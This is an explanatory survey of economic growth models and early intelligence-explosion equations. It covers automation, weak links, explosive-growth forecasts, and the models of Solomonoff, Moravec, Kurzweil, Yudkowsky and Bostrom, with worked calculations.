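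A decline within established fields also need not mean a decline overall, since researchers can move to new ones. In *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) sorted 300,000 economics articles published between 1950 and 2020 into 90 topics. A typical topic's share of publications rose and then fell, while the total number of articles kept growing. But the number of articles measures activity more than knowledge, and the figures for the whole American economy already include the benefits of moving to new fields.

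These challenges make the economy-wide estimate of φ very uncertain, and perhaps too low, but they give little reason to put it above 1.

### May a plausible model contain an infinity?

Some economists would rule out an exponent above 1 before looking at any data. In *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge*, Hakenes and Irmen (2005; journal version 2007) proposed the formal test mentioned earlier, which requires that knowledge not become infinite in finite time and that it fall to zero only in the infinite past. They took the first condition from Solow and added the second because they thought a growth equation should make sense for the past as well as the future.

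Sandberg summarises Hakenes and Irmen's result as showing that only exponential growth is possible. This is right for a fixed workforce, but if the population has always grown at a constant rate, even φ = 1 fails. Going back in time, the number of researchers shrinks so quickly that knowledge levels off above zero, which would mean that "knowledge was around before man". If φ is below 1, the model passes only for one exact starting level of knowledge. Hakenes and Irmen call a plausible evolution "a probability-zero event", and they reach similar conclusions when population responds to income.

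At that one starting level, technology would have grown at the rate λn/(1-φ) throughout history. Jones's equation therefore passes the test only if growth never sped up, which contradicts the historical record.

Sandberg argues more broadly that economists tend to choose equations for knowledge that rule out "unrealistic" explosive growth. As an example, he cites an earlier paper in which Hakenes and Irmen amended their model partly to prevent super-exponential growth. If modellers discard explosive equations in advance, the rarity of explosive growth in their models is no evidence that it is unlikely in reality.

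The charge is partly fair. Hakenes and Irmen say that many authors settled on Romer's equation, or on Jones's with a steadily growing population, because they focused on steady states, in which growth rates are constant. But Jones had a better reason than a dislike of infinities for setting φ below 1, since research effort had risen much faster than the growth rate.

Sandberg's point applies better to the assumption that the number of researchers grows at a rate fixed outside the model. That assumption may be reasonable when all researchers are human, since birth rates no longer rise with income. But it rules out any feedback from better technology to more researchers. If that feedback were strong enough, growth could explode even with φ well below 1.

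## What happens in growth models when machines can do the work of people?

Machines that could replace workers would supply this feedback, because factories can manufacture them. People invest part of the economy's output in machines, the machines increase output, and the larger output funds more machines. This is Kremer's loop with investment in place of births. The demographic transition ended the old loop, but investors can keep buying machines as long as doing so is profitable.

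In Solow's model, capital alone runs into diminishing returns because the same number of workers has to operate more and more machines. If machines can do everything that workers do, this limit disappears, and doubling the machines doubles output:

Y = AK

Capital then grows at the rate sA - w, where s is again the saving rate and w is the rate at which capital wears out. With s at 20% and w at 5%, growth is 1.7% a year if a machine produces a third of its cost each year (A = 1/3), and 15% if it produces its full cost (A = 1). So full automation leads to fast growth only if machines produce enough each year relative to their cost.

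If A also improves at a steady rate, the growth rate keeps rising, though output stays finite at every date. In their survey of this literature, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek call this a Type I growth explosion, and they call a finite-time singularity a Type II explosion. In a later version, they conclude that machines able to replicate themselves would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, whereas automating research alone might not.

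### Hanson's machine workers

Hanson built an early model of this kind in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998). In it, computers keep getting cheaper, and they both help workers and replace them. At first, computers take over only the few jobs where they have the largest advantage. This makes people in other jobs more productive, so wages rise. Once computers can do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices, while the economy grows at least ten times as fast as before.

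A simplified version shows where the speed comes from. Suppose that output depends on labour, ordinary capital, computers and a fixed supply of land, with exponents of 0.5, 0.28, 0.02 and 0.2. General technology improves by 0.5% a year, population grows by 1%, and computers get 10% cheaper. If people invest a constant share of output, ordinary capital grows at the same rate as output, g, and computing power grows at g + 10%. Then

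g = 0.5% + 0.5 × 1% + 0.28g + 0.02(g + 10%)

and g is 1.7%. If computers do all the work, they take over labour's exponent:

g = 0.5% + 0.28g + 0.52(g + 10%)

The growth rate g is now 28.5%. Nearly all the increase comes from the falling price of computers. If the price stopped falling, growth would drop to 2.5%, because land would limit it. Hanson took the price trend as given, so his model doesn't predict how long it would last.

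### Automating production, research or both

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat automation as something that spreads from task to task. (One of the two Joneses is Charles Jones, who corrected Romer's model.) Machines do some tasks and people do the rest. Suppose that machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year. If capital keeps pace and nothing else improves, output per person eventually grows at the rate

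g = x/(1 - σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. The formula applies when σ is below 1. At a σ of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives steady growth of 2%. Automation can therefore continue for centuries without making growth accelerate.

Whether growth explodes depends on which kinds of work machines take over completely. If they take over all of production but not all of research, output is Y = AK, where A is the level of technology and K is capital, and steady improvement in A leads to a Type I explosion.

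If machines take over research but not production, a finite-time singularity requires φ + η to be above 1, as in the model with capital in research, where η is the exponent on capital. In a fully automated laboratory, doubling the machines might double the flow of ideas, which would make η equal to 1. Any φ above zero would then produce a singularity. The estimate of φ for computer chips, about 0.8, meets this condition, but the estimate for the whole American economy, about -2, does not.

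If machines take over both, a singularity occurs no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find. The number of machine researchers grows at least exponentially, so A keeps rising, and a higher A makes the number of machines grow faster. With the economy-wide estimates (λ = 1 and β = 3.1), capital eventually grows hyperbolically, in proportion to (T - t)^(-4.1). Its growth rate then rises by about 18% each time capital doubles.

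### Tasks that stay slow

A few tasks that machines cannot do might be enough to prevent this. The economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, because their products become cheap. Spending shifts towards services such as nursing and teaching, where productivity rises slowly. Aghion, Jones and Jones write that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

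For example, suppose an economy needs two equally weighted tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If it performs amounts x and z of them, output is

Y = 1/(0.5/x + 0.5/z)

At first x, z and Y are all 1. If machines make the first task 100 times as productive, output rises to 1.98. If they make it free and unlimited, the term 0.5/x falls to zero and output is 2. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* similarly estimates that writing 100 times faster might only double the economy.

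More generally, if tasks that account for a share s of spending become free, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 - s))^(σ/(1 - σ)).

| Elasticity of substitution | A third of spending becomes free | Half becomes free | 95% becomes free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 8 times | 8,000 times |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

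The result depends heavily on an elasticity that economists find hard to measure, especially when most tasks become free. The calculation also assumes that nobody changes jobs. If the workforce in the example were split evenly between the two tasks and everyone moved to the slow one, z would double and output would reach 4.

### Weak links in American history

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the slow tasks "weak links". The usual example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed in 1986 because a single seal failed. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that a desk computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

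In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how much automation contributed to American growth. They had ChatGPT list essential tasks in various industries and judge when machines took them over, a method they admit is a "heroic measurement". On these estimates, the share of tasks in private business that people still do fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, about 1.7% a year. Machines also improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

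If machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, at least 87% of later productivity growth would have been lost, assuming an elasticity of 0.3. With an elasticity of 0.1, the figure is 57%. The exact number is therefore doubtful, but the contribution from machines taking over new tasks is large in both cases.

Jones and Tonetti then model a loop in which new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They measure the strength of the loop with a number they call Φ. If every task is eventually automated but the last ones take forever, growth explodes when Φ is above 1. When Φ is below 1, growth settles at

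g = Φn/(1 - Φ)

where n is population growth.

In their first case, AI continues the trend of automation in private business, and Φ is 0.95. Growth would eventually reach 19% a year, but it would rise very slowly, to only 2.5% in 2075. Income per person in 2060 would be 13% above the old trend. Because Φ is so close to 1, a small measurement error could change the long-run prediction from steady growth to a singularity, but it would matter much less for this century. Even if Φ were 1.05, their approximate formula would put the singularity a thousand years away.

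In their second case, all machines improve as fast as computers have, and Φ is about 2. Growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. But the simulated economy grows by 4.2% a year in 2020, about twice the actual trend, so the dates are probably too early even if the mechanism is right.

People who expect faster growth mostly accept the logic but question the pace. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come earlier than Jones allows for. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

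With an elasticity of 0.3 in the earlier formula, g = x/(1 - σ), growth of 10% a year from automation alone would require machines to take over 7% of the remaining human tasks every year, about four times the historical rate. Earlier machines each did a narrow range of work, so that rate is weak evidence of how fast a technology that can learn many jobs at once could take over tasks. But the last tasks may be the hardest. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will speed up only after machines have removed the vast majority of weak links.

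### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He considered two ways one could happen. Consumers might spend a growing share of their money on information goods as these became cheaper, until this fastest-growing sector made up nearly the whole economy. Or computers might replace workers so easily that capital took a growing share of income, while productivity and wages rose ever faster.

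Nordhaus derived seven tests from these ideas, and the data met two of them. Capital's share of income was rising, and information technology made up a growing share of the capital stock. Even those trends would have taken roughly a century to reach a singularity. The other five tests were negative, including the one for accelerating productivity.

Capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, according to the figures Jones and Tonetti use. At that pace it would reach 100% in the 2170s. Nordhaus's tests are a good check on claims that a singularity is already visible in the economy. They are less useful for warning of a sudden change, because most of the signs would appear only after machines had begun replacing workers on a large scale.

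### The case for explosive growth

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, examined whether world output might grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. He explained past growth much as Kremer did, and argued that if AI replaced human labour, every important input could again increase with output. He judged such explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

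Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the 2017 paper, praised the study's balance in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*. FAI's *The limits to explosive growth* was more critical, calling such work useful as a thought experiment but limited in method. It cites the historian Ian Morris, who points out that even a century of ordinary growth could not come from just making today's economy 30 times bigger, because there aren't enough resources. This is a good objection to growth from producing more of the same goods, but growth can also come from new goods and from using less material to make them.

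Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the debate in 2023 for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. They gave three reasons to expect explosive growth: an AI workforce would restore increasing returns, that workforce could expand very quickly, and rapid automation would produce a large jump in output. They considered nine objections and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. The institute's summary, *Explosive Growth from AI*, singles out regulation as an objection that could be decisive. Governments might restrict AI enough to prevent the acceleration, and a growth model cannot predict whether they will.

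Besiroglu defended the case in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy. Clancy warned that a model's harmless simplifications may start to matter when it is applied far outside the conditions it was built for. Besiroglu replied that growth had accelerated on roughly this scale before, and that countries catching up with richer ones have often had double-digit growth. The second precedent is only partly relevant because those countries could copy existing technology, while the leading economies would have to invent theirs, though AI might make invention much faster.

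Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) turns the argument into a simulation. Investors decide how much to spend on computing, more computing lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The first version produced very fast growth partly because it left out obstacles that real investors and workers would face. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a version that adds uncertainty among investors, friction when workers change jobs, and benefits of AI development that investors cannot capture. In that version, world output still grows by 12% a year once AI does 40% of tasks. A few ordinary frictions therefore do not return the model to normal growth, but this result does not establish that AI will reach 40% or that the model includes the frictions that matter most.

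### Research sectors that speed one another up

Most of these models have a single kind of technology. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research into sectors, where advances in one help research in the others. Progress can then accelerate even if every sector would slow down on its own.

A simplified example has two sectors, software (A) and computer chips (B). AI does all the research, and the amount it does depends on AB, since better software and better chips both make AI researchers more productive. Leaving out constants, the two growth rates are

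(AB)^λ/A^β₁ and (AB)^λ/B^β₂

where β₁ and β₂ measure how fast ideas get harder to find in each sector. Both rates can stay constant only if λ/β₁ + λ/β₂ is exactly 1. Above 1, growth accelerates to a singularity. Each fraction is one sector's returns to research effort, so the returns of the two sectors add up. If they are 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chips, neither sector could sustain growth alone, but together they reach 1.3.

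The economy can strengthen this loop. Suppose the returns add up to only 0.9, but each 1% rise in AB also increases output enough to pay for 0.2% more computers. The total is then 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08, which is enough for a singularity. In general, according to Davidson and colleagues, growth explodes if technological and economic feedback together overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

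They add that bottlenecks do not change this result if automation advances fast enough, an assumption that Jones and Tonetti doubt. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows that the bottlenecks may also be inside AI research itself.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates about a 65% chance that the chip technology loop could sustain acceleration on its own, and about an 80% chance that the chip production loop could. These estimates are judgements. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the combined loop. They multiply the elasticities along each feedback path and add up the paths, so a total above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration. By their rough calculation, reaching that threshold would require each extra point on an index of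 AI capabilities to raise productivity in AI research by 15%. The actual figure has been about 9%, though it seems to be increasing.

### Will growth soon reach double digits?

Several people at AI companies expect very fast growth within a decade or so. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10 to 15% a year. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, has advised people to allow for the possibility that the economy will double in the 2030s.

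Moll and Imas (2026) answer "probably not" to the question in their title, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They expect AI to become extremely capable and agree that textbook models allow explosive growth, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline, though they don't present it as a forecast or a ceiling. They suggest asking how rich people will be on a given date before choosing a growth rate. Output would double in 15 years at 4.7% growth a year and grow tenfold over the same period at 16.6%.

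In their view, double-digit growth requires five conditions to hold at once. AI must automate work quickly throughout the economy. People must keep spending heavily on what it automates, rather than on human services or scarce physical goods. Buyers must want the output, and firms must be willing to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain. Finally, automated research must make technology grow explosively.

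The last condition seems too strict for a short burst of growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. American growth reaches 15% a year, though faster research contributes very little to it. The model also has weak links, with an elasticity of 0.5, and assumes no rapid progress in robots.

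Fast growth is possible in that scenario because a limited gain arrives quickly. In the two-task example, making one task free can at most double output. If that takes 20 years, it adds about 3.5% a year to growth, but if it takes five years, it adds nearly 15%. Weak links limit the size of the gain but not how quickly it arrives, so growth could reach double digits for a few years and then fall back. Lasting explosive growth requires new tasks to automate or strong feedback from research.

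Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios, in which output in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or, in the extreme case, 32% higher than it would be without AI. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* puts the resulting American GDP at $34.1, $36.3 and $44.4 trillion. Jack Clark quoted the last figure in his Bangkok speech, but NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) reports that he expects AI to spread through the economy more slowly than its abilities improve.

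The outcomes below differ mostly because of what each model or forecaster assumes about automation.

| Source | Growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, first case | 2.5% in 2075 | Automation continues its past trend |
| Moll and Imas | 4 to 5% as a baseline for 10 to 15 years | AI spreads slowly, and people spend more on what it cannot do |
| Jones and Tonetti, second case | Nearly 10% by 2040 | All machines improve as fast as computers |
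| Epoch AI, with frictions | 12% for the world | AI does 40% of tasks |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15% by 2030 | AI does almost half of cognitive work by 2030 |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% by 2040 | Automation comes much earlier than Jones assumes |
| Davidson and colleagues | Singularity within six years | Full automation of software research, with 5% elsewhere |

These results differ more because of the speed of automation than because of the form of the equations. How soon machines can do physical work matters too, because automating only cognitive work would leave construction, care and manufacturing limiting growth. The results also depend on whether research feeds back strongly into further automation. This feedback makes little difference by 2030 in the Anthropic model, which omits some feedback loops and cannot produce a singularity, but it accounts for the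 whole result in the model by Davidson and colleagues.

Another uncertainty is how much more computation people will buy as it gets cheaper, which Quiggin (2026) examines in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. If a 1% fall in price raises use by more than 1%, spending on computation rises and AI could take over a growing share of the economy. If use rises by less than 1%, spending falls, and AI may transform coding and mathematics but leave most other work unchanged. For decades, use has risen by about 1% for each 1% fall in price, so information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. This elasticity of demand is distinct from the elasticity of substitution between tasks, but both affect whether the fast-growing part of the economy becomes large enough to raise overall growth.

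Rising use of AI is poor evidence by itself of faster economic growth. Huxiu's *AI正在重写经济增长* (2026) discusses a claim by the investor Cathie Wood that a 25-fold rise in AI use within a year could bring double-digit growth. Wood's firm also says that the cost of running AI has fallen by more than 90%. If both figures cover the same work, spending rose at most 2.5-fold. The firm reports a 99% fall in cost for some tests, and at that rate spending would have fallen by three-quarters. Spending is also a rough guide to the benefit, since people may value the work far more than they pay for it.

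The two sides have also made a bet, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, by the end of 2033, real American output per person rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. Otherwise, Moll and Andrew Ho win.

Ho put up $200,000 of the $240,000 staked by Moll's side, against $60,000 from MacAskill's side, which bet on fast growth. At these four-to-one odds, the bet favours MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20%, and Moll's side if it is below. A single year of such growth would be enough for MacAskill's side to win, even if growth then returned to normal.

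### Output and productivity so far

Economists disagree even about AI's effect over a single decade. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 studies that put different numbers into the same formula. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate about 0.7 points. Either gain would be hard to see in a few years of data.

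American output grew at an annual rate of 1.5% in the second quarter of 2026, below the 2.1% that forecasters had expected, according to Huxiu. Productivity looks better on some measures. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that it grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. He thinks that companies have finished much of the costly reorganisation that a new technology requires and are beginning to see the benefits.

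Delo's *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije* cites a less encouraging measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. By that measure, productivity at the end of 2025 was only 0.2% higher than a year earlier. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026) expects the gains to stay invisible until companies use AI to build new things, not just to cut costs.

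These figures rule out the possibility that an economic explosion has already begun, but they are weak evidence about the 2030s. Spending on data centres raises output even if AI does nothing useful, and in the extreme Anthropic scenario almost all of the extra growth comes after 2027. A better early sign would be a sustained rise in the share of human tasks that machines take over each year, especially outside software.

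## How did computer scientists and philosophers first model machines that improve machines?

In economists' models of automation, the feedback loop usually runs through the whole economy. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have written equations for a shorter loop, in which computers do the research that improves computers. Good had described this loop in words, and Chalmers later examined its logic, but neither calculated how long it would take.

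### Solomonoff's research community

Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every two years. If the researchers are programs running on those computers, each doubling also makes them work twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the whole series adds up to four years. Ord uses this example to introduce a model by Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning.

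Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from a price of computing that halved every four years. He expected the halving time to drop to two years once there were as many machine researchers as human ones. His equations are less simple than the series above, because somebody has to buy the machines:

dC/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = aC

C is the size of the computer science community, including both people and machines, and x is computing power per dollar. Both start at 1, when the community is entirely human. R is yearly spending on machine researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the human community. Solomonoff set a at log(2)/4, or about 0.173, so that people alone would double x every four years.

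The second equation means that dx/dt = aCx. Multiply both sides by R, and replace Rx on the right with dC/dt:

R dx/dt = aC dC/dt

Integrating gives Rx = aC^2/2 plus a constant, and the starting values make that constant R - a/2. Since Rx is also dC/dt,

dC/dt = (a/2)(C^2 - 1) + R

Once C is large, the squared term dominates and growth is hyperbolic. With any positive R, the community becomes infinite at a date given by the blow-up integral:

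T = 2 arctan(√b)/(a√b), where b = 2R/a - 1

If b is negative, the inverse hyperbolic tangent of √(-b) replaces the arctangent, and √(-b) replaces √b in the denominator. The wait is 4.5 years if R is 1, 11.0 years if R is 0.1 and 21.4 years if R is 0.01. Solomonoff gave slightly too high figures of 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51, which Sandberg repeats in his survey.

Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. When R is small, each further tenfold cut adds only about 13 years, because a poorly funded project can wait for computing to become ten times cheaper, which takes about that long at the old rate.

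Solomonoff thought that hardware with the power of a human brain might cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, roughly a match for the world's computer scientists, would then have cost $100 billion, but only $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 would make R equal to 0.1, and the equations would reach infinity in 2036. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but thought that the community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

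Even that relies on the equations where they are least believable. With R at 0.1, the community doubles in 5.3 years, grows tenfold in 9.8 and a hundredfold in 10.9, about six weeks before the equations reach infinity. By then the price of computing is halving every two weeks, faster than any factory could retool.

The other weak point is the assumption that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, which the history of chip research contradicts. Diminishing returns would not necessarily remove the singularity. If progress slows by a factor of x^β as computing improves, the same derivation makes dx/dt roughly proportional to x^((3-β)/2), and x still reaches infinity in finite time when β is below 1. Based on figures from Bloom and colleagues, β is about 0.2 for chips.

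Solomonoff thought he might have underestimated the price of brain-like hardware by a factor of three to ten. But he also suspected that he had overestimated the size of the machine needed by at least as much, because the parts of one large machine would work together better than separate scientists do.

### Moravec's surprise

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec used only two quantities, the world's knowledge W and the speed of computers V, and left out money. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = e^W. For example, if a better algorithm halves the work and a better circuit doubles the number of components on a chip, the computer becomes four times as fast.

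If people do all the research at a steady pace, W rises in a straight line and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do it all, dW/dt = V, and V reaches infinity in finite time. Moravec considered a mixture most realistic:

dW/dt = 1 + V

The 1 stands for people and V for computers. The solution is V = 1/(e^(-t) - 1), where t is negative and the singularity comes at t = 0.

In this version, progress might not speed up noticeably until the singularity is close. If people alone would double the speed of computers every two years, then when computers contribute 1% as much as people, the singularity is about 13 years away, but progress is only 1% faster than it would be with people alone. When computers contribute a tenth as much as people, the singularity is about seven years away. When they contribute equally, it is exactly two years away, and when computers contribute ten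 times as much, it is a little over three months away.

Moravec soon decided that V = e^W was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He tried weaker assumptions, but the singularity was hard to eliminate. It disappeared when V = W, which gives exponential growth, but returned when V = W^2, where he had expected tamer growth.

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec explored the gap between the two. In every row of the table, W starts at 1 and initially rises at the same speed.

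| dW/dt | W at time t | When W becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| W | e^t | Never |
| W(1 + log W) | e^(e^t - 1) | Never |
| W^1.1 | (10/(10 - t))^10 | t = 10 |
| W(1 + (log W)^2) | e^(tan t) | t = 1.57 |
| W(1 + log W)^2 | e^(t/(1 - t)) | t = 1 |
| W^2 | 1/(1 - t) | t = 1 |

So Moravec had already found the boundary that Ord described in 2026. When W is huge, a growth rate of W^1.1 is far larger than one of W(1 + log W)^2, but W takes ten times as long to reach infinity under W^1.1 because it grows more slowly at the start. The date when W reaches infinity therefore depends mostly on the returns over the next few doublings.

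### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil used the same two quantities but wanted a curve that speeds up without reaching infinity. His equations are in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together they make W grow exponentially at the rate c₁c₂. Kurzweil then added the resources that society devotes to computing, N, which grow exponentially at a rate c₄:

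N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV

The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂N. Because N grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, and the level of knowledge is a constant multiplied by

exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t))

This is doubly exponential growth.

Sandberg questions why N should grow independently of knowledge, since more knowledge would presumably enlarge the economy that supplies N. If N rose with even a small power of W, dW/dt would contain W to a power above 1, and there would be a singularity. Kurzweil's own appendix supports this objection, because he writes there that the growing power of technology makes the economy grow. His model avoids a singularity only if this feedback is very weak, for example logarithmic.

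As evidence, Kurzweil says that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the time he wrote. Over equal periods, doubling times shrink by equal fractions on a doubly exponential curve but by equal amounts on a hyperbola, as in the sequence three, two, one. If those figures are for 1910, 1955 and 2000, the hyperbola's doubling time would reach zero in 2045. Three round numbers are too few to choose between the curves, but they don't favour Kurzweil's doubly exponential one.

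Kurzweil defended his choice in a discussion with Vinge and Moravec, which Sandberg quotes. He found it hard to justify, in theory, a growth rate proportional to W raised to a power above 1, where W is the amount of knowledge. He preferred a rate proportional to W log W, by analogy with a network. If the Internet doubles in size, it serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only logarithmically. The analogy is loose, because a network's value to its users is not the rate at which it produces new knowledge.

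Kurzweil also argued, correctly, that a finite world could not hold infinite knowledge, but this objection applies almost as much to his own curve. Suppose that W starts at 1, initially grows fast enough to double in a year, and follows the double exponential in Moravec's table. It would pass 10^43, Sandberg's limit in bits for a one-kilogram, one-metre system, in less than seven years. A finite world must stop both curves, so its finiteness is no reason to prefer either one before it reaches its limit.

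### Returns on thinking

Sandberg concluded in 2010 that there was a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur. Solomonoff and Moravec had modelled faster or more numerous researchers, but not more intelligent ones. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that he thought a model of an intelligence explosion needed to include the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which are the gains in thinking ability that a system gets by using its present ability to improve itself.

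He explained the idea with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of k new ones, and k was 1.0006. The neutron count doubled every two minutes, which gave the team time to shut the reactor down. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If k had been 1.0006 even without counting the late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

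Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI. If k is below 1, self-improvement dies out. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up an economy that still does most of the work, a view he associated with Hanson. An explosion needs a k well above 1 from quick improvements, such as better software or more rented computers, that don't have to wait for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky's example of a fizzle is a system whose work w yields a return of only log w. With w at 1,000, the return is 6.908. Adding that to the original work raises the next return to 6.915, and further rounds hardly change it. Search problems that become exponentially harder, such as chess, might behave like this. But he also noted that better programs had raised chess ratings by hundreds of points on less hardware than the champion machine Deep Blue used, and that evolution had not taken ten times as long to get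 from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He thought these observations described different parts of one complicated function, and that choosing one of them as the model for AI was a mistake.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments came close to a calculation. Kurzweil had suggested to him that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as machines got smarter, so that Moore's law would continue at its old pace. Yudkowsky replied that if chips were that hard to improve, human engineers with unchanging brains could not have improved them exponentially. This overlooks how much the number of engineers grew, although he mentions Intel's rising research spending elsewhere in the paper. However, the low β for chips suggests that the difficulty rose too slowly to cancel the feedback, so his conclusion may still be right about chips.

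Yudkowsky left the model as an open problem. He wanted researchers to turn each side's view into growth curves, discard those that history contradicts, and eventually assign probabilities to the rest. He expected this to answer a few yes-or-no questions and thought it would show that an intelligence explosion would occur, but he did not expect it to give a date.

### Bostrom's ratio

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom offered a much simpler formula:

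rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes optimisation power as the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance as how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom called the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days.

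The ratio separates two questions that people often confuse. Effort will probably rise as a system starts to contribute to its own improvement, but progress accelerates only if difficulty, or recalcitrance, does not rise just as fast. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) works out two cases in which effort rises linearly with intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises linearly with intelligence, growth eventually becomes linear. In a third case, which can be added to Benthall's two, effort still rises with intelligence but recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to it. The rate of change is then proportional to intelligence squared, and there is a singularity.

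Benthall then argued that recalcitrance would be too high for an intelligence explosion. In his analysis, a machine that makes predictions can improve its accuracy only until its calculations are perfect, and its speed only to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently choose better starting assumptions without evidence, and it has to interact with the world to get more data. These limits are real, but they matter only to a machine that is near them. A program that uses a thousand times more computation than necessary could still improve a lot on the same hardware.

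He was more convincing when he pointed out that Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, optimisation power or recalcitrance. Without a separate way to measure recalcitrance, one can choose whatever value makes the equation true, so the equation would fit any history of AI.

A participant in the reading group's discussion similarly found the argument too qualitative to distinguish AI from other technologies, and wanted to know how much effort would grow and when the system would start to provide most of it. The participant also questioned one of Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance, that a new human-level AI could quickly read the whole Internet or buy more hardware, because developers would probably have used such easy gains before reaching human level. Developers have since trained language models on much of the Internet while the models were still far less capable than people, which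 supports this objection.

### Why nobody could fit the numbers

All these models depend on how much faster research goes when the machines doing it improve. No author could measure that, because machines did almost none of the research. Solomonoff reported in 1985 that Eurisko, a program that had discovered useful rules of thumb in several fields, had failed to find good rules for improving itself. Moravec rescaled his equations to remove every constant, and Kurzweil's data came from computers that people had designed.

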